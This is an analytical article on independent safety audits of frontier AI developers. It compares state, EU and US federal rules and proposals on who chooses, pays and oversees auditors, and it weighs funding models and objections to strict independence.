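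The emergency management agency and the attorney general can ask for access to the report, but the developer's redactions apply to them as well. The Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so its drafters expected the state to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in a lawsuit. Ordinarily, only the developer and its auditor will read the whole report.

#### Fines for the developer, none for the auditor

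A developer that skips its audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit might cost $1 million or more, so the fine for skipping a first audit could be no more than the cost of the audit itself. Damage to the developer's reputation and the higher fine for later violations are better reasons to comply than the first fine.

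The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that signs a false report, so L in the truthful-reporting inequality comes only from general laws on fraud and negligence and from the auditor's reputation. The Act also gives the developer a new reason to resent an honest auditor, because a finding that the developer broke its framework is evidence the attorney general could use against it.

### California sets rules for auditors

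California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. Neither requires a developer to have an audit.

The first, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates an official status for auditors with proven expertise in judging AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency must decide by January 1, 2028, how auditors can gain and lose the status of "independent verification organisation". Grounds for losing it will include misrepresentations in an audit report, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law instead requires the agency to consult working groups that include safety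 experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

An organisation can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. The organisation must not depend on the company for its operations or management, and the company must not control its conclusions. The law does not include financial dependence among these prohibitions, although it separately requires that financial relationships not affect the organisation's judgement. An organisation that earned most of its income from one developer might therefore still qualify.

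A developer could have a legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. This may encourage audits, but a company that wants evidence for its defence will prefer an auditor likely to find little wrong.

#### How an auditor enters the register

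From January 1, 2029, the second law prohibits anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that checked whether a developer was following SB 53 would probably have to register, while one that only measured a model's hacking ability would not.

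To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and provides its contact details, any certifications, a list of the laws it audits against, a description of its services and its standard procedures. The law doesn't require an exam, and applicants have to prove little, so it makes sense that the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

The rules on conflicts are more detailed than those in Illinois. A registered auditor may not:

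- audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a tie by itself
- evaluate a system or process that it materially designed, built or operated for the company
- let a member of the audit team seek or accept a job with the company during the audit
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

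The first rule would probably be a problem for Accenture as an auditor of Anthropic, since their joint business group is clearly a business tie. The second addresses the kind of self-review that compromised Andersen's audits of Enron. But the legislature dropped an earlier provision that would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, so an auditor can sign a favourable report and apply for a job there days later.

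Licensed accountants can satisfy these rules by following their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the state's accountancy board investigates. These provisions make it easier for the large accounting firms to enter the field, and those firms have more practice with formal independence rules than most AI evaluators do.

The auditor delivers its report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The report must list any gaps in the evidence or access, which would be useful to outsiders if they saw it. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for violations or refer it to the attorney general. It may investigate after a complaint, and the law protects an audit firm's employees who make one, but nobody regularly inspects auditors' work as the PCAOB does for financial auditors.

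### New York and the audit that disappeared

Early versions of New York's RAISE Act would have required annual audits of large developers, in terms much like those Illinois later adopted, but the enacted law does not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) states that neither New York nor California requires independent audits. Both states do require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit mandate Illinois's most significant departure from the New York and California laws.

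Other states may follow Illinois. When AB 1405 was a bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it as preparation in case the law later required such audits. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". New audit bills could well pass that year, but the only state mandate so far does not begin until 2028.

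### Outside evaluators in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risks, but does not require them to use outside evaluators. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice agree, with two exceptions, to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests.

A developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through a full risk assessment. This could cover a slightly cheaper version of an existing model, where a second outside evaluation would waste scarce experts' time. The exemption is weak because the developer makes the comparison itself, and so decides whether any third party will examine the model. A series of small updates could also make a model very different from the last version that outsiders tested.

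The other exception applies if the developer searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because there are so few evaluators, some developers will search in good faith and find none. But a search can also fail because of the developer's terms, since an evaluator may decline a job that comes with a week's access and a gag clause. A regulator reviewing a failed search should therefore ask what terms the developer offered.

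The code concerns evaluations and does not provide for a general audit of the company. It leaves the choice of evaluator to the developer.

The European Commission's own power to evaluate models, in force since August 2026, is stronger. Its AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's documents do not show whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and they must be independent of every AI developer. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and can fine a developer that refuses.

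Under the code, developers choose their own outside evaluators, while the Act lets the Commission send in others. If the Commission repeated even a few of the developers' outside evaluations, it would be more likely to discover a false report.

### The White House Accord

The U.S. federal government has so far relied on a pledge. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

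Each company promises four layers of checks. It will monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team will make sure the monitoring works. It will also work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls operate as intended (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

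Sending reports to the board is better than sending them to the managers whose work the auditor has examined. But Enron also had a board committee that received reports from its auditor, Andersen, and the committee did nothing about the practices Andersen described.

The pledge on auditors is much looser than Illinois's law. It does not define independence, set a date or promise to publish anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the pledge does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the industry as "police yourselves".

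Those meetings could matter even in Illinois, where auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". No generally accepted standards exist yet for auditing frontier AI safety. If the signatories write the best practices, the audited companies will have shaped the auditors' methods.

The Accord says it might make sense to turn these steps into law. Today, a company that fell short of them would break a public promise made at the White House, which may embarrass the company but carries no fine.

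### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The House referred it to committee on July 23, and it was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Under the bill, an independent organisation would have to determine that a developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer kept its own promises, while an auditor under the FRONTIER Act would also have to judge whether those promises were good enough, which is harder. A weak framework could therefore pass an audit in Illinois but fail one under the Act. But judging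 whether promises are good enough also depends much more on the auditor's opinion, so a client's interests could influence the result more easily.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long promoted this approach, says the bill would license competing verification organisations and let each develop its own methods. The government could revoke a licence if an organisation's work proved inadequate in practice. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

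If a catastrophe were imminent, the bill would let the government restrict a model, and a developer that disobeyed would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify its order.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk. Illinois passed its audit law before the bill was introduced, but courts may have to decide whether a duty that starts in 2028 counts as "new". Illinois lets developers comply with a federal rule instead of its own only if the federal rule requires audits at least as strict, so the White House Accord would not qualify.

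### Does any of them break the link?

The table applies the five questions to each law or pledge.

| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who grants access? | Who controls publication? | Who can punish a false report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | Developer, under a legal duty | Developer must publish the report but can redact it | No penalty for the auditor in the Act |
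| California | Developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer | Developer, with no duty to grant it | Report goes to the developer, with no duty to publish | State can end an auditor's registration or special status |
| New York | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Left to the parties | Developer, which promises appropriate access | Mostly left to the contract | No penalty for the evaluator in the code |
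| Evaluation by the European Commission | Commission | Commission | Commission can demand it | Commission, within confidentiality rules | Commission can replace its experts |
| White House Accord | Company | Not specified | Company | Not specified; reports go to the board | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Probably the developer, from licensed organisations | Probably the developer | Developer, under a federal duty to have an audit | Developers must publish reports on their models | Government can revoke a licence |

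Only an evaluation by the Commission removes the auditor's dependence on the company it audits. The developer cannot choose the evaluator, withhold its fee or refuse it access to the next model, so p in the truthful-reporting inequality is close to zero. But the Commission decides when to use this power, and the history of bank supervision suggests that officials can be slow to act on what they already know. The power is also meant for particular cases, whereas the Illinois audit will be annual.

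Illinois and California both forbid auditors' fees that depend on the audit's result. This rule is necessary, but it addresses only the crudest form of influence. A developer in Illinois can still drop its auditor after an unwelcome report, as the factories in Gujarat could.

Illinois requires each large developer to pay a share of the state's costs of administering the Act. The state could in principle have collected auditors' fees in the same way, but it chose to let developers and auditors handle that payment between themselves.

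California's register could raise the penalty for lying. Suppose an auditor expects $5 million of future work from each of four clients, and an honest report has a 50% chance of losing one of them. Honesty then costs the auditor $2.5 million on average. If it were caught lying and struck off the register, it would lose all four clients, or $20 million, so it does better by being honest if the chance of getting caught is above 12.5%. That chance may well be lower, because outsiders will rarely see the report and the agency has no inspection programme. A complaint would most likely come from an employee of the audit firm.

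The threat to revoke a licence under the FRONTIER Act works similarly. The Act's supporters hope that competition will improve the verifiers' methods, but New York garages that faced more competition gave more lenient emissions tests. If developers choose among licensed verifiers, the government will have to check the verifiers' work often enough to outweigh the developers' preference for leniency.

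### The case against mandatory audits

The software industry told legislators in 2025 that audits were expensive and the field still immature, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). The cost objection is not strong for the companies that Illinois covers, because a $1 million audit would take at most 0.2% of the revenue of a company above the $500 million threshold.

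The cost may be a bigger problem for auditors. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the state's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the 2025 version of the register. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered all of this, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might decide not to register. The enacted version may cost less to run, and the legislature could subsidise it.

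A shortage of auditors is a more serious obstacle, given how hard METR has found it to hire. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that licensing would create the supply by attracting former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government institutes. Guaranteed demand probably would attract people, and Illinois has given them until 2028. Only a handful of companies need an annual audit, which also helps. But auditors who used to work for a developer raise the familiarity problem, and California's rule would make some of them wait a year before auditing work they knew well.

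Even with enough auditors, the audits could become a formality. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors. A supporter of the bill answered that business could not work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could build the same public confidence in AI.

The Chamber has a point about the missing standards, since California's law requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The comparison with finance also makes the bill look somewhat stronger than it is, because the bill does not provide for published opinions or regular inspections of auditors. Gujarat's court-ordered audits show how a mandate can fail without such support.

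But waiting for standards could take a long time, since auditors develop them partly by doing audits. Illinois's published reports would let outsiders compare audit methods across companies. If the reports listed no deviations at any developer year after year, that would be a reason to look more closely at the auditors.

Some critics are also suspicious of outside audits because the companies support them. OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for third-party audits, though not the whole bill. The proposal draws on a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" that Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, praised the Accord's multiple layers of audits. Companies may like audits because they expect to choose the auditor, or because they hope a federal law will replace stricter state ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation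 and the other groups behind the September letter asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

A company can have more innocent reasons for wanting a mandate. A developer that already pays for outside scrutiny would like its competitors to pay for it too, and customers will value a favorable report more if the auditor was free to write an unfavorable one. The terms companies will accept matter more than their motives. A developer that supports mandatory audits could show that it wants independent ones by also supporting a rule that someone else chooses the auditor.

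## Proposals for choosing and paying auditors independently

Illinois will require audits but let developers choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues warned in January 2026 that this arrangement has caused recurring problems in other industries. They set out how much auditors should see, who may be an auditor, and who should check auditors' work, but they don't recommend a way to pay for audits, which other researchers have tried to do.

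### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor can check for itself.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it must take on trust | Length and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; written statements about training; a few key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
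| AAL-2 | Samples of training and test logs; records of compute, incidents and decisions; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving it | Months; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Every model, including its internal calculations, and any process, decision or employee the auditor asks about | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year |
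| AAL-4 | Also tamper-evident records from the hardware and short-notice inspections of buildings | That nobody has found an unknown way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model it examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They count METR's first review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the earliest AAL-1 audits.

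The levels also differ in how much they reveal about the company as a whole. A developer runs many models at once, including internal ones with fewer safeguards, so an accurate report on its best-known product can still mislead readers about the developer's risks.

Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, mainly because an auditor cannot easily tell whether it has seen everything. Someone could switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. A full account of what the company's chips were doing would make it harder to hide work, but it is technically difficult. Rewards for whistleblowers would help reveal omissions that employees know about.

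Findings also go out of date when the company changes a model or its filters, so the upper levels need constant monitoring. The evidence that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, can show that a statement about private data is true without revealing the data, but they still need too much computation for large-scale use. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's test, but only on small systems.

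Brundage and colleagues suggest embedding auditors in companies as a simpler form of constant monitoring. METR's donor-funded team at Anthropic already has some features of AAL-3. But the team cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models, whereas an AAL-3 auditor could examine anything.

### Rules for auditors and someone to enforce them

Brundage and colleagues borrow most of their independence rules from finance.

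- Shares: a lead auditor may not directly own shares in the company under audit. Other members of the team must disclose any they own.
- Income: no single client should provide a material part of an audit firm's revenue. Brundage and colleagues leave the exact limit open because there are so few developers.
- Consulting: a firm keeps its audits strictly separate from advice and other services.
- Cooling-off periods: these apply to moves in both directions between developers and auditors.
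- Contracts: standard terms stop a company from shopping for an auditor that will accept less access or independence.

Other proposals are stricter about shareholding and consulting. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would exclude anyone who owns shares in the company, or whose immediate family member does, and would bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, states that an organisation should not provide services to developers and later audit them.

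Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB to enforce the rules. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. A government would approve its standards, but as a private body it could pay more than a government agency to compete for experts. To keep any one government or industry from controlling it, they suggest drawing money from several sources, having more than one government appoint board members, and including significant representation from outside AI and auditing. The cuts to the PCAOB's budget in 2026 are a good reason to have several sources of money.

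The overseer could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access, but in AI two honest teams can disagree about the right answer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest another method, used in forensic laboratories, of mixing unmarked test cases into an evaluator's ordinary work. An overseer might, for example, give an evaluator a model with a known fault, so that the right answer is already established. A developer would probably have to help prepare a convincing fake.

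### Who could pay instead

Brundage and colleagues called for urgent research on other ways to pay auditors, and for progress by the end of 2026. Under their own scheme, an AAL-3 audit requires money from someone other than the company being audited. The table lists the main options.

| Option | Who appoints the auditor? | Who pays? | Who decides on access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary industry fund | The fund | Developers together | Developer |
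| Compulsory fund | A committee at the fund | Developers, through a fee | An arbitrator, if the developer objects |
| Assignment by a regulator | Regulator | Developer | Regulator, if the law gives it the power |
| Licensed private regulators | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Private regulator, under its contract and licence |
| Insurance | Insurer | Insurer, out of premiums | Developer, which may lose its cover if it refuses |
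| Public institute | Government | Taxpayers | Developer, unless the law requires access |

#### A fund that developers pay into

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would hold the money, decide which evaluators qualify, choose one for each assessment and pay it. Evaluators would stop assessing a developer after a set period. As with METR's donations, a shortage of qualified people would probably limit the work before a shortage of money did.

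An evaluator paid from a shared fund could displease one developer without losing that developer's fees. But it would still depend on the developers as a group, because they would finance the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to recruit the founding members and provide the initial money. Members who disliked a series of harsh reports could pay less or press the fund to choose more lenient evaluators.

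A trust gives an auditor some protection from the company that funds it. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, gets its money from an irrevocable trust that initially received $130 million over six years. The trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies wholly on Meta to top up the trust.

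They would therefore make the fund compulsory. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in funding for evaluators, but their design is the most detailed of those compared here.

1. A law requires developers to pay a fee in advance, on a scale that reflects how much work their models will take to evaluate. A public body approves the fees and the budget.
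2. A fund administrator collects the money and invites evaluators to bid. Each bid contains a plan for the evaluation and the evidence it needs. Neither developers nor evaluators help govern the administrator.
3. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rules out bids that are technically inadequate, then compares the prices of the rest. The developer may object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but it cannot pick another.
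4. The administrator pays the evaluator as it completes each stage, whatever it finds. Finding more faults earns it nothing extra.
5. A reserve pays for repeat tests and for responses to incidents. Neither the developers nor the first evaluator can veto this work.

Independent payment does not help an evaluator if the developer withholds the information it needs. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting an arbitrator make binding decisions about access. They would also allow "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a developer could not pass by withholding records.

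This plan removes the developer's power over the evaluator's income more completely than the voluntary fund does. However, an evaluator that had a dispute with the administrator might have no other customer. Like the PCAOB, the administrator would also need a public body to approve its budget. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the evaluators' licensing body from political shifts and funding restrictions, but most of the institutions in their plan do not exist yet.

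American drug companies have paid compulsory fees to fund government reviews of their products since 1992, which shows that such a fee can last. But these companies need approval before they can sell a drug, so they have a reason to want the reviewer well funded. AI developers in the United States don't have this reason because they need no such approval.

#### A regulator that assigns the auditor

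A simpler option is for a regulator to choose the auditor and the company to pay. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a "skilled person" review of a firm it regulates. Either the FCA or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. When the FCA appoints the reviewer, the firm cannot reward a lenient one with the next review, but it may still have other business to offer. This option would therefore also need a ban on such business.

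The reviewer now depends on the regulator's goodwill. A regulator that has approved a developer's safety plan may not want to read that the plan is failing, and one that is building a case against a developer may want a harsh report. Assigning auditors by lottery, as in Gujarat, would weaken both pressures if there were enough qualified auditors to draw from.

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a variant in which the government licenses private regulators and every developer must hire one. Clark's employer, Anthropic, would be one of these developers. The government sets the outcome it wants, and the private regulators work out how to achieve it. They can set requirements, monitor developers and, with the government's authorisation, fine them.

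In one example, about biological weapons, the government would announce a date by which developers must hire a licensed company to attack their models and look for weaknesses. A group of experts would license only companies whose work justified high confidence that terrorists could not get significant help from a developer's model. The experts would keep checking the companies and raise the standard as methods improved.

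Developers could choose and switch regulators. Hadfield and Clark argue that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency, because a regulator that missed the government's target could lose its licence. Their argument is convincing when the government can measure the outcome, as with accident rates for self-driving cars. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, because a careless test and a thorough one may look equally successful until there is an attack.

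In the truthful-reporting inequality, the proposal raises L through the threat that a regulator will lose its licence, but leaves the developer's power over V and p unchanged. Hadfield and Clark accept that this threat has to be realistic. The government would need enough expertise to judge the regulators, and enough regulators that it could do without any one of them. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of such a market, assumes a government strong enough to make AI companies use a regulator. It also raises the possibility that the regulators' founders would come from the AI companies, which would bring back the familiarity problem.

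#### An insurer with its own money at stake

An insurer that covers a developer against claims loses money if it underestimates the risk. The insurer could choose the auditor, pay for the audit out of premiums, and use the report to price the policy or refuse cover. The auditor would then work for a client that wants an accurate assessment, which is why Brundage and colleagues think this model deserves particular attention. Two contributors to their paper work for the AI Underwriting Company, which presumably stands to gain from a market in AI insurance.

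These proposals have a precedent in Germany. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery there in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. According to Koivula and Tlaie, it became the first TÜV, one of the inspection bodies that now test cars and medical devices.

But an insurer has a financial interest only in the losses it has insured. Suppose a policy pays out at most $100 million, and each year there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that does $100 billion.

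| | Average yearly cost to the insurer | Average yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | $1 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophe | $100,000 | $100 million |

The insurer would want its auditor to focus on the accident, although the catastrophe is 100 times worse for society. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect insurance to work better for everyday risks of using AI than for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They report that some insurers have begun to exclude all harm caused by AI.

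Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers offer lower premiums to developers that undergo credible evaluations. They think this would need strong liability laws, since a developer that will never have to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to insure against it. The discount would not make evaluators independent if developers still chose them. An insurer also has little reason to publish a report that its competitors could use.

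#### A public institute

Government institutes already test models without taking developers' fees. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, the UK's institute had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million, making it larger than METR and Apollo Research combined. Its staff can work with the security services on subjects that private evaluators cannot discuss.

Its weakness is that politicians decide what it does. The Biden executive order that President Trump revoked had also told the US standards agency to write guidance on testing AI for dangerous abilities. The Trump administration's plan also supported AI evaluation, so such work can survive a change of government, though its priorities may change. A government that wants its country's companies to win a technological race may also be reluctant to publish bad news about them.

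Developers can also keep their power over access, since the US and UK institutes have relied on voluntary agreements. Hadfield and Clark observe that neither country requires developers to use the tests that government bodies create. The European Commission can demand access, but its officials decide whether to do so.

### Objections to strict independence

Developers argue that the real expertise is inside their companies. Outsiders who know nearly as much often share the insiders' background. Kalkar and colleagues cite work from the Center for Democracy & Technology that describes close social ties between evaluators and company staff, and warns of a "monoculture" in how they think about risk. But an auditor can use insiders' knowledge without letting them decide the result, as the NTSB does with a manufacturer's engineers after an air crash. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open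 Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly suggested that AI developers produce the basic risk models and outsiders use independent information to challenge them.

Strict rules could also shrink a field that is already too small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. A ban on holding shares would exclude some of them, because former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys that found auditors lack shared standards, tools and legal protection, and these gaps also limit the field.

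The best reply is to apply the strictest rules to the people who make the final judgement. If ten developers each had an audit team of 12, the ban on shares would affect ten lead auditors, and the other 110 people would only have to disclose their shares. This is a compromise, because a lead auditor who relies on a specialist's findings may also take on the specialist's bias. The compromise should become less necessary as the field grows. Brundage and colleagues propose recruiting academic researchers, who often have the technical skills and could work on audits alongside their studies or teaching.

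Wider access gives spies and competitors more people to target. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. But they point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. In a merger, for instance, a "clean team" may read confidential files because its members take no part in decisions where that knowledge would be an unfair advantage. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises and each see only part of the secret material.

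These precautions reduce the risk of theft but don't remove it, and a stolen model could do more harm than a stolen balance sheet. But auditors can learn a great deal from logs, decision records and interviews without holding a copy of the model. The risk of theft justifies controlling how auditors work, but it is a weaker reason to let the developer choose them.

The hardest objection to answer is that an audit can make an unsafe company look safe. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that failed to get the top rating for a bundle of mortgages from one agency could go to another, and investors trusted the resulting rating. A badly informed public might have been more careful with no rating.

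Some proposals would stop companies from shopping for their auditors. Others would limit the claims that can be based on an audit. Brundage and colleagues would require each report to state its assurance level and what it left out, and would downgrade a certificate when the system changes materially. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to one version of a system and one use, and would require a public statement of the finding's limits.

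Such labels work only if people see them. A company could still advertise that it had "passed an independent audit" without disclosing that the audit was at AAL-1 and covered a model it has since replaced. An overseer would therefore need to regulate how companies quote their audits, as well as the auditors themselves. Brundage and colleagues also warn against rewarding shallow audits with broad protection from lawsuits, which would leave almost everyone except the developer worse off.
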